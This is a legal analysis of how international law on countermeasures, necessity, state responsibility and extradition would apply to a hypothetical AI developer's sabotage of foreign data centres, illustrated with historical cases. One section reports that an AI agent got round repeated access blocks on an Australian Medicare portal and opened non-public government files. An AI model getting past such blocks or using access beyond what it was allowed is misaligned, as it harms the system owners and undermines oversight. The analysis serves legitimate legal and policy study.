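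A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has committed a wrongful act against it, and a reasonable mistake about that is no excuse. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked legal exercise about a country that ignores cyber attacks from its territory, puts the burden of proof on the injured state and notes that international courts tend to want "clear and convincing evidence".

A countermeasure is a response to a breach by a state, so nobody can take one against a company as such. The company's crime does not release the attacked state from its obligations to the company's home state. A countermeasure against the home state may still harm the company indirectly. If the attacked state lawfully suspends a trade agreement, firms that lose business or even go bankrupt cannot complain that the measure was aimed at the wrong party.

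The law is less certain if the developer has rights of its own under an investment treaty. When Mexico taxed drinks sweetened with corn syrup, American investors sued, and Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States. Two arbitral tribunals held that countermeasures could not defeat the investors' own claims. A third accepted that they could in principle, but rejected Mexico's defence on the facts. An attacked state that seized the developer's local offices as a countermeasure would also risk losing a claim brought by the developer.

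A countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state end any continuing breach and make reparation, not to punish it. The home state's duty to pay compensation survives the end of the attack, so countermeasures can still be lawful at that point, though self-defence usually is not. But if the home state has stopped its wrongful conduct and paid, the victim state could hardly keep the home state's airlines grounded to extract an apology.

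The procedure has two steps, which may come close together or even at the same time:

1. The struck state calls on the home state to meet its obligations.
2. It gives notice that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offers to negotiate.

An injured state may skip notice of countermeasures if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. The International Law Commission had in mind a responsible state that would empty its foreign bank accounts on hearing that a freeze was coming. According to CCDCOE, several governments go further for cyber operations and would dispense with prior notice where it would expose sensitive capabilities or make the measure ineffective. An injured state planning to covertly enter a government network would therefore probably not have to announce the date, but it would still be wise to first demand action from the home state.

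A countermeasure should be reversible as far as possible, so that both sides can return to their obligations afterwards. Grounding an airline is easy to reverse, but wiping the home state's land registry can be reversed only if a backup exists.

A state taking countermeasures must still meet some obligations. It may not threaten or use force, breach fundamental human rights or violate any other peremptory rule. A few of the Tallinn experts would have let a state answer a small use of force with equally limited force, as Judge Simma had suggested in 2003, but most disagreed, and the Articles exclude it. The struck state must also respect diplomatic inviolability. It may expel the home state's ambassador but may not search the embassy for the developer's contracts.

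The struck state must end its countermeasures once the home state has complied. It must also suspend them if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. A home state under pressure can therefore have the measures suspended by ending its own failure and accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If it then ignored the Court's orders, the struck state could resume its countermeasures.

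### Proportionality in the *Air Services* award

The leading decision on how severe a countermeasure may be arose from a dispute over a change of aircraft. In February 1978 the American airline Pan Am told the French authorities that it would resume flights from the West Coast to Paris via London, moving its passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to the smaller 727. France refused, saying its 1946 air treaty with the United States did not allow a change of aircraft size in a third country. Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London with everyone still on board.

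The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. At the end of May its aviation board ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am out. The order never took effect, because the two governments agreed on 11 July to arbitrate. The tribunal's binding ruling on Pan Am's flights favoured the airline. Its opinion on the American order was only advisory, but lawyers have relied on it ever since.

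In the *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the arbitrators said that a countermeasure must have some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach, which can be judged only approximately. They considered both the losses to Pan Am and Air France and the principle at stake, because the United States had built its whole aviation policy on similar agreements with many countries. On that basis, they found that the US order against Air France did "not appear to be clearly disproportionate", but admitted that neither side had given them enough evidence to be sure. Paul Reuter, the French arbitrator, accepted the reasoning but had serious doubts about the result.

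The tribunal also refused to ban countermeasures during negotiations, although it warned that they invite retaliation. It said they should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". In its view, states lose the right to begin countermeasures once a tribunal can order interim measures that would serve the same purpose.

Under Article 51 a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The Commission chose this stricter wording because it feared that the 1978 *Air Services* test, "not clearly disproportionate", would leave too much room for abuse. The countermeasure upheld in *Air Services* is therefore probably close to the outer limit of what a state can justify.

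In the invented case, the home state let an outage run 15 days longer than it had to, which cost one struck state 450 million dollars. The countermeasure should be measured against that inaction, which is a less grave wrong than an attack. Grounding the home state's airlines for a season, at a cost to them of perhaps 100 million, looks commensurate. Closing every port to its ships, at a cost of several billion, does not, and a court might take the excess as a sign that the aim was punishment. The struck state could argue from *Air Services* that the principle matters beyond the money, since every country has an interest in governments controlling companies that can disable computers abroad. That argument would justify going somewhat above the struck state's losses, but not many times above them.

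### Due diligence as the way in

If the company acted alone, the right to take countermeasures depends on whether the home state breached its duty of due diligence.

CCDCOE's exercise covers both such a breach and the response to it. An aircraft crashes in state B after a cyber operation from state A disrupts air traffic control, killing scores of people. State B asks for the attackers' servers to be shut down and gets no reply, and state A says its law does not let it interfere with private infrastructure. A week later, floods of traffic disable hundreds of state A's government servers. If state B is behind them, according to the analysis, state A's inaction is a continuing wrong that entitles state B to respond for as long as the inaction lasts. The flood of traffic is also reversible. The weak point is proportionality, because although state B can cite the danger of another crash, its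 operation has stopped electronic prescriptions, tax returns and public transport tickets, which had nothing to do with state A's refusal to help.

The developer's home state would be in state A's position if it left the company free to carry out a second strike. If the state had acted promptly on everything it knew, it would not have breached its obligations and there would be no right to take countermeasures, no matter how many people the first strike killed.

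All this assumes that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, which several governments dispute. If it does not, a home state that merely tolerated the developer has breached no such duty, and grounding its airlines would be unlawful unless the victim state could identify another obligation that the home state had breached. CCDCOE's example is the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aviation, which obliges its parties to warn likely victims and help with prosecutions. An extradition treaty might also provide one, if the home state refused to hand over suspects whom the treaty covered. But that breach would justify pressure to carry out the treaty and would not support a claim for the ruined data centres.

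### Whether states that were not struck may join in

Each attacked state can take countermeasures for its own injury. A small state may have little to withhold from a powerful home state, so it would want its allies to act too. Rule 24 of the Tallinn Manual allows only the injured state to take countermeasures, and governments have since disagreed about whether other states may do so.

| Position on countermeasures by states that are not injured | Governments |
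|---|---|
| Allowed in support of the injured state | Costa Rica, Estonia |
| Open to help at the victim's request, in limited circumstances | New Zealand |
| Allowed in particular for breaches of peremptory rules | Ireland, Poland |
| Not enough practice to say that the law permits them | Canada |
| Not allowed | France |

CCDCOE treats Estonia's view as a proposal for developing the law. Outside cyberspace, supporters can cite more state practice. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand banned Argentine imports at Britain's request, apparently contrary to world trade rules. Since 2022, Western governments that Russia did not attack have frozen about 300 billion dollars of its central bank's reserves. State immunity would normally protect these reserves, though the governments have rarely described the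 freeze as a countermeasure. In 2001 the Commission found the practice sparse and left the question open in Article 54, which preserves other states' right to take "lawful measures" without defining them.

Those precedents concerned invasions. A failure to restrain one company breaches a duty owed to the countries the company harmed, but it is much harder to describe as a wrong against the whole international community. The struck states' allies therefore probably could not take countermeasures on the Irish or Polish view, though they could on Estonia's. Under either view, they could lend engineers, expel diplomats and exclude the developer from their own markets, because those steps need no legal justification.

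### The plea of necessity

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. After other attempts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. Liberia had done nothing to Britain. Britain offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested.

The Commission cites the episode as support for the plea of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to avert disaster. Because the plea does not depend on another party's wrongdoing, a state that has been attacked may still rely on it when it cannot attribute the attack to the home state or prove that the home state's officials were careless. Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual recognises the plea for cyber operations.

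Article 25 states the conditions in the negative, to stress that the plea is exceptional:

- The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community.
- The obligation itself must not exclude the plea.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

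The International Court of Justice accepted these conditions as customary law in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work, fearing for its wetlands and for Budapest's drinking water, and later pleaded "ecological necessity". The Court agreed that the environment was an essential interest. But it found that the dangers were uncertain in 1989 and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, including negotiation. Hungary had also contributed to the situation by agreeing to speed up the project only three months before it stopped work.

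The Court also rejected Czechoslovakia's defence that its 1992 diversion of most of the Danube into its own canal was a lawful countermeasure. It held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. A state that has been attacked can likewise break the law by responding disproportionately, even if the other state broke the law first, as Hungary had.

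Several governments accept the plea of necessity for cyber operations. In a 2024 statement collected by CCDCOE, Austria listed it among the grounds that may excuse a cyber activity. France does not rule out invoking it against a cyber attack that falls short of an armed attack but endangers a vital interest. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. Germany includes the protection of its citizens from serious physical harm, but warns against assuming too quickly that an essential interest is at stake.

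### Entering a server to stop a second strike

Suppose an engineer at the developer warns a struck state on Wednesday that the company will disable a hospital network at noon on Friday, with a command sent from a server it rents in its home state. The home state takes the warning seriously, but a judge there cannot hear the police application until Monday. The home state has arguably done its best, so countermeasures are unavailable. The struck state's cyber unit could enter the server on Thursday night and delete the program.

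Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign server violates sovereignty, so a cautious victim state would prepare a plea of necessity.

Patients' lives are plainly an essential interest, and a dated plan from an insider makes the peril grave and imminent. It is harder to show that there is no other way, because the Commission excludes the plea if a lawful alternative exists, even one that costs more or is less convenient. The struck state must therefore ask the hosting company to suspend the account, and find out whether the hospitals can disconnect for the weekend. Cancelling routine operations for two days would be expensive but would count as an alternative, while cutting off intensive care monitors would not.

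The operation must also stay narrow. Deleting one program on one rented server hardly affects the home state's essential interests, but it would affect them if the same server helped to run that state's railways. The struck state may not also copy the developer's AI models, because the plea covers only what averts the danger. It must also avoid physical damage, which could turn the operation into a use of force.

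The home state might reply that the attacked state contributed to the danger by not fixing a known flaw in the hospital network. The contribution has to be substantial, and a late software update probably would not qualify. The objection would be stronger against a government that had ignored its own auditors for two years.

The plea of necessity is much weaker if the developer threatens only another outage in AI training. A state could call its AI industry an essential interest, but it would risk losing only money and time, and it could usually keep the new centre offline for a few days until the home state's judge had ruled.

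If the home state had ignored Wednesday's warning and due diligence binds it, the struck state could defend the same operation as a countermeasure. It would not have to show that it had no other option, as it would under necessity. But a countermeasure is supposed to induce the home state to act, and deleting the program does what the home state should have done itself. The struck state could answer that its operation also ends the continuing breach, but it would be safer to plead both countermeasures and necessity.

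### Necessity as a defence of the strike

The developer says it acted to prevent a catastrophe. Necessity in international law excuses states, so the company could at most raise a similar defence in a criminal court. But its home state might plead necessity if it had ordered or adopted the strike, or had let it happen. Another government that had given the developer computing power or the locations of the sites might do the same.

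The interest at stake would be the easiest part of the plea to establish. Article 25 covers the interests of the international community as well as those of the state, and human survival would surely qualify.

The Commission requires the peril to be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible". The Court accepted in 1997 that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, and the Commission tolerates some scientific uncertainty as long as the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A general theory that advanced AI will probably escape control does not meet that standard while informed experts disagree about it. The home state would have a better case if it held evidence about a particular system, such as test results showing that one of the targeted centres was weeks from releasing a system its engineers could not contain. It would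 still need separate evidence for each of the other centres on the developer's list.

The home state would find it harder still to show that there was no other way. It could have given the evidence to the governments concerned, gone to the Security Council or restricted chip exports, and the Commission counts action through other states and international organisations among the alternatives. The home state might reply that it had no time, or that the host governments were themselves driving the race. But a strike that rivals can undo by rebuilding in six months may not safeguard anything, and a measure that only postpones a catastrophe is hard to describe as the way to prevent it. By threatening to attack every rebuilt centre, the developer concedes that a single strike would not be enough.

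Supporters of the strike would argue hardest over the bar on harming other states' essential interests. Read literally, Article 25 forbids any serious impairment, so the plea fails if the strike closed hospitals, whatever it prevented. The Commission, however, explained that the interest protected must outweigh the others on a reasonable assessment. On that reading, preventing extinction outweighs almost any outage, but the argument depends on proof of the peril. If a small chance of an enormous harm were enough, any government could justify nearly any act against its rivals by describing a terrible enough future. The Commission wrote the article with such abuses in mind, recalling that Germany had pleaded necessity for occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914.

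The plea of necessity also cannot excuse a deadly strike if the ban on force is a peremptory rule, as many lawyers believe, because Article 26 allows no excuse for breaching such a rule. The International Law Commission says that Article 25, which covers necessity, was not meant to settle when states may use force abroad. The plea could therefore help only if the strike stayed below the level of force, as one that merely causes an outage may.

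A home state with a large AI industry would also have to explain its own part in the danger. If it had subsidised its developers, relaxed its rules to keep them ahead and refused international limits, it would have contributed to the race it claimed to be protecting everyone from. Tribunals have applied this condition unevenly. Argentina pleaded necessity for emergency measures it took during its financial collapse of 2001 and 2002. One tribunal rejected the plea in 2005, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis, but another accepted it in 2006 for about 17 months of the same crisis. A small state that had no AI companies and only supplied the developer with the locations of the centres would have a stronger case on this point, but it would still have to prove the peril and show that nothing less than sabotage could have averted it.

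## What the home state would be pressed to do

The struck states would probably start by demanding that the home state disown the strike, arrest the executives, seize the developer's systems, admit foreign inspectors and pay for the damage. International law supports only some of these demands, and many of those only if the home state has itself broken international law.

### What a state owes after a wrongful act

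Articles 30, 31 and 34 of the 2001 Articles on state responsibility set out the duties to end a wrongful act, give assurances against repetition and make reparation. Reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction, alone or combined.

If the developer has locked the struck states' servers and the home state has wrongly failed to act, giving those states the key would be restitution, which means putting things back as they were. Restitution takes priority over compensation unless it is impossible or out of all proportion, so a home state that could unlock the servers could not simply pay for them instead. It would owe money for burned-out chips. Satisfaction, usually an admission or apology, covers injuries that money cannot measure. The injured state may not demand it in a humiliating form.

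The leading case on assurances concerned Karl and Walter LaGrand, German brothers whom Arizona executed in 1999. Officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate, and Germany wanted the United States to guarantee that this would not happen again. In 2001 the International Court of Justice held that an American programme to train and inform officials met Germany's general request for an assurance, although no programme could rule out every future mistake. The home state likewise could not promise that no company would ever attack again, but it could show that it had taken custody of the attack tools, put a monitor in the company and changed its licensing law. The Court said in 2009 that it would order assurances only in special circumstances, because it presumes that states act in good faith. A published threat to strike again would probably count as a special circumstance.

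A home state that did nothing wrong owes none of this. According to the older authorities, it must still investigate the attackers, and wherever it has a duty of due diligence, it must also act on any threat it knows about.

### Prosecuting or extraditing

No general rule obliges a state to hand over criminals, but some treaties require it to extradite a suspect or put the case to its own prosecutors. Three of these treaties might apply to the developer's executives.

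| Treaty | Conduct it covers | Would it fit the strike? | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Intentional hacking, damage to data, and serious interference with computer systems | Yes, including an outage | About 80 states, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China, India or Russia |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Much the same core offences | Yes, for states it binds | It needs 40 ratifications to take effect; 72 signatories in October 2025, without the United States |
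| Terrorist Bombings Convention (1997) | Attacks with explosive, incendiary or other lethal devices on public places and infrastructure | Only if the developer used something like a bomb or an armed drone | About 170 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council |

The Budapest Convention fits best, but its duty to prosecute is limited. The home state must prosecute at the struck state's request only if it has refused extradition because the suspect is its own national or because it claims jurisdiction itself. Only parties can invoke the convention. China is not a party, so if its data centres were among those disabled, it would have to rely on another treaty with the home state or on goodwill.

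The Terrorist Bombings Convention imposes a stronger duty and has far more parties, so attacked states would be tempted to stretch it. A data centre that serves the public could count as an infrastructure facility. But malicious code is hard to describe as an explosive or incendiary device, even if it causes a fire by making a cooling system fail.

Executives might also argue that their offence was political because they wanted to change other countries' AI policy. Many extradition treaties let a state refuse to hand over political offenders. The bombings convention excludes that objection, while the Budapest Convention leaves the grounds for refusal to domestic law and other extradition treaties.

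The International Court of Justice ruled on a duty of this kind in 2012, in a case Belgium brought against Senegal for neither trying nor extraditing Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, whom victims accused of torture. The Court held that the Convention against Torture obliges a state to prosecute, and that extraditing the suspect relieves the state of that obligation. Senegal had to submit the case to its prosecutors without delay and could not plead lack of money, but it did not have to secure a conviction. A home state whose prosecutors honestly concluded that they could not prove their case against the developer's chief executive would therefore have met its obligation under such a treaty.

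### Demands that go further than the duties

| Demand | Is there a legal duty behind it? |
|---|---|
| Disown the strike | No. Silence is not normally adoption, but a clear statement removes the doubt |
| Arrest the executives | Not as such. The duty is to investigate and, under some treaties, to put the case to prosecutors |
| Seize the developer's systems | Only if the attack is continuing or threatened and nothing milder would stop it |
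| Admit foreign inspectors | No, unless a treaty or a binding Security Council decision requires it |
| Pay for all the damage | Only for damage the home state's own breach caused, unless the strike was its own act |

Governments that have been attacked rarely limit their demands to those in the right-hand column. How much they have obtained has depended mostly on their power and on how badly the other government wanted normal relations.

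### The Jameson Raid

In the 1890s the British South Africa Company governed what became Rhodesia under a royal charter. On 29 December 1895 its administrator there, Leander Starr Jameson, led about 500 armed men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic rich in gold. He meant to join a rising by foreign residents of Johannesburg, but the rising failed, and Boer forces captured the raiders on 2 January.

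Britain disowned the raid while it was still going on. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, had the British high commissioner in Cape Town issue a proclamation telling British subjects not to help. A messenger reached Jameson with an order to turn back, which he ignored. The Transvaal's president, Paul Kruger, then handed the raiders over to Britain for trial. In July 1896 a London jury convicted Jameson and several of his officers of preparing a military expedition against a friendly state. Jameson was sentenced to 15 months in prison but was released early because he was ill.

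The Transvaal claimed about £678,000 for its costs and another £1 million for "moral or intellectual" damage. The claim was still unsettled when Kruger met the high commissioner in June 1899, four months before Britain and the Transvaal went to war.

Britain quickly did most of what a home state should do, but the effect was spoiled because Jameson's sentence looked light and part of the British public treated him as a hero. The poet laureate wrote verses in his honour, and he became prime minister of the Cape Colony in 1904. Doubts about what London had known also spoiled the effect. In 1897 a parliamentary committee censured Cecil Rhodes, the company's founder, and cleared Chamberlain, but the company withheld some of its telegrams from the committee, and many historians believe that Chamberlain knew at least of the plan for a rising. States that were attacked would likewise ask for the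 developer's messages to ministers, to find out what the home government had known.

Under today's rules, the Transvaal would also have had a good argument that the raid was Britain's own act, because the company exercised governmental authority and Jameson was its chief official in the territory. That argument would not apply to an ordinary AI developer, which has no governmental authority. Britain did take control of the company's armed police, which is the sort of assurance against repetition that an attacked state would want.

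### Lockerbie and Bin Laden

The American and British governments made wider demands after the Lockerbie bombing. In November 1991 they called on Libya to surrender the two suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' acts, disclose all it knew about the bombing and pay compensation. In January 1992 the Security Council, in Resolution 731, urged Libya to respond fully to these demands.

Libya answered that the Montreal Convention on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try its own nationals, and it sued both governments at the International Court of Justice. On 31 March, before the Court had ruled on Libya's request for interim protection, the Council adopted Resolution 748 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures. The resolution required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed an air and arms embargo. Two weeks later the Court refused Libya's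 request, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. The Council could take away the home state's choice between prosecuting and extraditing the developer's executives in the same way.

In January 2001 Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands convicted one suspect, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, and acquitted the other. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each victim, in instalments linked to the lifting of sanctions. The Council lifted its own sanctions the next month. Libya had met most of the demands almost twelve years after the two governments first made them.

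The Council used similar means against the Taliban. Resolution 1267 of October 1999 demanded that they hand over Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him over the bombing of two American embassies, or to one that would send him to such a country or bring him to justice. When the Taliban refused, the Council froze their funds and banned their flights. It treated their sheltering of terrorists as a threat to peace, so it did not have to find that they had taken part in the bombings. In 2002 it extended the freeze to people and organisations connected with Al-Qaeda and the Taliban wherever they were. So the Council could, in principle, order every state to freeze the developer's accounts without accusing the home state of anything.

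The Taliban lost power two years after refusing to surrender Osama bin Laden, but the attacks of September 2001, not the refusal, led to the invasion. No permanent member of the Security Council was willing to use its veto for the Taliban or Libya.

### Pressure on Russia over ransomware

The United States had no such means against Russia in 2021, when a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline and the company shut its East Coast fuel line for about five days. Colonial paid the hackers roughly 4.4 million dollars in bitcoin, and American investigators soon recovered about half of that by value. In June President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits. In July, after another Russian-speaking group, REvil, struck hundreds of businesses through an IT supplier, Biden told Putin that the United States expected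 Russia to act if given enough information, even if the state had not sponsored the attack.

On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had raided REvil at American request and detained 14 people. An American official said one of them was responsible for the pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and cooperation collapsed. In 2024 a court in St Petersburg gave four of the group sentences of four and a half to six years, for offences that centred on stolen payment data rather than the American victims.

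For a while, Russia acted on requests backed by evidence and the prospect of better relations, but it stopped as soon as it had less to gain. An attacked state dealing with a nuclear-armed home state can expect similarly limited cooperation. It may get arrests, but it will have little say over the charges.

### The Medicare portal

A small, unplanned breach in Australia in 2026 is the closest an AI developer has come to harming a foreign government. On 18 June an internal OpenAI model, which staff had asked to research public spending on medicine, ran into repeated blocks on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model got round them, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Investigators have found no sign that it reached patients' records.

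OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. These dates come from almost 100 pages of official messages tabled in parliament on 23 November and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of the country's "extreme concern" and objected to both the delay and the way the company had given notice. He also announced a taskforce and said the government would take advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. All the steps he listed were domestic. He was in New York for the UN General Assembly at the time, but he does not appear to have asked the US government for anything, and Australia has not publicly claimed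 that the United States broke international law.

Politics may have played a part in that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the Americans had already criticised Australia's social media ban for children under 16. But a legal claim would have been weak anyway. Australia's own statement on due diligence is worded as if a state must actually know of the operation, and there is no public sign that American officials knew of this one before OpenAI reported it. The United States was also a victim, as agents had got into sites of its Commerce Department and its Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. If OpenAI had told an American agency in August, and the agency had kept quiet for a month, Australia would have had the beginnings of a case.

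Australia's follow-up dealt mostly with the company. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company's response "was not good enough". He confirmed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a safety regulator that could punish companies for hiding incidents or refusing independent tests. Companies would also have to report misaligned behaviour by their models, and the bill should reach parliament in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

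No prosecution has followed. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police said in November they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

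Australia could avoid involving the home state because OpenAI apologised, answered questions and stood to lose a market. The damage was also "relatively minor", according to Marles, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A developer that announced its attack and defended it would give a government none of these reasons. According to EJIL: Talk!, such incidents have so far caused disputes between companies or between companies and governments, but may soon affect relations between states.

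### What prosecutors could use at home

A home state that wanted to act would look first at its hacking law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. The developer's announcement would supply much of the evidence, including evidence of intent. The developer's lawyers would probably plead necessity, but American courts have interpreted that defence narrowly. In 1984 four peace activists used a jackhammer on a missile silo in Missouri, hoping to help avert nuclear war. An appeals court rejected their necessity defence two years later, partly because they could have campaigned lawfully.

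British law fits a deadly strike even better. Since 2015, causing serious harm to human welfare through unauthorised acts on a computer has been an offence punishable by up to life imprisonment, whichever country the harm occurs in.

Neutrality laws would be harder to use. An American statute dating from 1794 makes it a crime, with up to three years in prison, to prepare or join a "military or naval expedition or enterprise" from the United States against a country at peace with it. Britain convicted Jameson under a similar law. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that engineers typing commands in an office were on a military enterprise. Conspiring to destroy property abroad is a separate American offence with a sentence of up to 25 years, but it covers foreign government property and certain public facilities, so it might not protect a private data centre.

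Intent is hard to establish if the developer's AI agents acted without orders. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish 2026), a law firm's alert on the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that a company might still be liable under a provision on reckless damage, for instance if it switched off a model's safeguards and left it a route to the internet. The alert cites the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

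The argument has a gap, because the provision requires recklessness about the damage but intentional access. Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI's testers believed they had confined theirs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has ruled on the point. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may have to act because hacking law assumes a human who meant to break in. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the remaining liability gaps especially serious for companies that develop the models.

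Australia's review proposed a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply where a company's model does harm and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The test is close to due diligence, but applied to the company instead of the state. A home state without such an offence could be unable to convict anybody.

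### Embracing, sheltering or disowning

If the home state clearly adopted the strike as its own, it would owe reparation for all of it, not just for its own carelessness. France had to make reparation after its agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in July 1985, killing a photographer. It denied involvement for two months and then admitted it. France and New Zealand asked the UN secretary-general to settle the matter, and in 1986 he ruled that France should apologise formally and pay New Zealand 7 million dollars. That case involved one ship and one death, whereas a government that adopted the deadly strike could face claims for hospitals and data centres in several countries. It might also turn a disputed private attack into an armed attack by a state. Its legal advisers would urge ministers to say at most that they shared the developer's worries about AI.

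Sheltering the developer is less reckless and, for many governments, more tempting. A state could do this by ignoring requests, opening an inquiry that never ends, or charging the chief executive with a minor offence. None of this makes the strike the state's own act. But if the developer could still attack, other states could accuse the home state of being unwilling to stop it, and those that regard due diligence as binding would call the sheltering a breach and might take countermeasures.

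A president who pardoned the executives would be forgiving the strike without adopting it as the state's own act, and the Janes award treated a failure to punish as a separate and lesser wrong. But if a treaty required the home state to put the case to its prosecutors, a pardon issued to prevent that would probably breach the treaty. If the pardon came with words such as "they did this for their country", the states that were attacked would quote them as evidence of adoption.

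The home state would have the strongest legal protection if it disowned the strike and backed this up with action. On the first day it could state, if true, that no official had ordered or approved the attack, and warn every country on the developer's list. The police could take control of the accounts and tools the company had used, recover any keys and copy the records before anyone deleted them. Over the following weeks prosecutors could open a case, and ministers could invite the struck states' investigators to see the evidence, since a short visit may harm the home state less than months of suspicion.

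If a home state did this, other states could hardly call it unwilling, and they would have no continuing breach on which to base countermeasures. But its good conduct afterwards would not cancel its responsibility if officials had ignored a warning before the strike or ministers had secretly ordered the attack.

The developer's home state could also pay without admitting liability. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The United States paid Japan 2 million dollars the next year, expressly without reference to legal liability. The home state could recover the money from the company, or make the company pay directly. The struck states might prefer a quick payment to years of litigation over what its officials should have known.

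### The Security Council and the Court

If the home state chose to shelter the developer, the struck states could take the Lockerbie route only if no permanent member of the Security Council vetoed it. The leading developers are concentrated in two of those members, China and the United States. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully. The Council has seldom enforced this rule, which does not cover binding measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of any veto, but it can only recommend sanctions.

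A rival's veto might be less of an obstacle than it looks. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Graham Webster of Stanford saw common ground between the American and Chinese governments in stopping misuse by third parties. Vinh Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that trust was so low that only a serious incident would force them to agree. An American developer's strike on Chinese data centres might be such an incident, but it might just as easily convince Beijing that Washington was behind it.

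The International Court of Justice would be unlikely to hear a case, because fewer than half of the UN's members have accepted its jurisdiction in general terms. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has, and its declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so Australia or India could not rely on it.

A treaty may instead give the Court jurisdiction, as the Montreal Convention did in Libya's case. The Terrorist Bombings Convention has a similar clause, but the United States and China opted out of it, and the convention hardly fits a cyberattack. The Budapest Convention allows disputes to go to the Court only if both sides agree.

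An attacked state that won its case might still not get the home state to comply. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. The judgment still made it harder for the United States to claim that the law was on its side, and that might be the most an attacked state could hope for.

### Why the home state might hesitate

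The first reason a government might not disown the strike, although that is clearly the safer course in law, is that it may have gained from it. Suppose the strike sets the foreign rivals of the home state's AI industry back by six months. Ministers who never wanted the attack may still be slow to undo its effects, and a slow investigation is much easier to defend than open support. But the struck states would notice if the police took three weeks to find an office with a public address.

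Seizing the systems could also harm the home state. The developer's models may run in its tax offices, hospitals and armed forces, and the developer's data centres may hold model weights that intelligence agencies want to keep from foreign investigators. A government could limit the harm by taking over the company's management and leaving its ordinary services running, but few governments have the necessary lawyers, engineers and emergency powers ready.

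Domestic politics may also discourage the home state from punishing the executives. If the public believed the developer had saved the world, a jury might refuse to convict, as some in London had hoped Jameson's jury would. Ministers might worry that a trial would expose what officials had discussed with the company. And if the home state, like China and Russia, does not extradite its own citizens, it may not be able to hand the executives over even if the government is furious with them.

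In the most alarming case, the home state cannot control the developer. A company able to disable well-defended data centres abroad could presumably disable some at home, and ministers might fear that a police raid would set off an attack on their own power grid. That fear would explain a delay only if officials used the time to prepare, for instance by disconnecting vital systems and asking the struck states for technical help. If the government kept its fear secret, it would look to other states as if it were sheltering the company. Admitting the fear would let it argue for more time, but would also reveal that it could not stop an attacker on its own territory.
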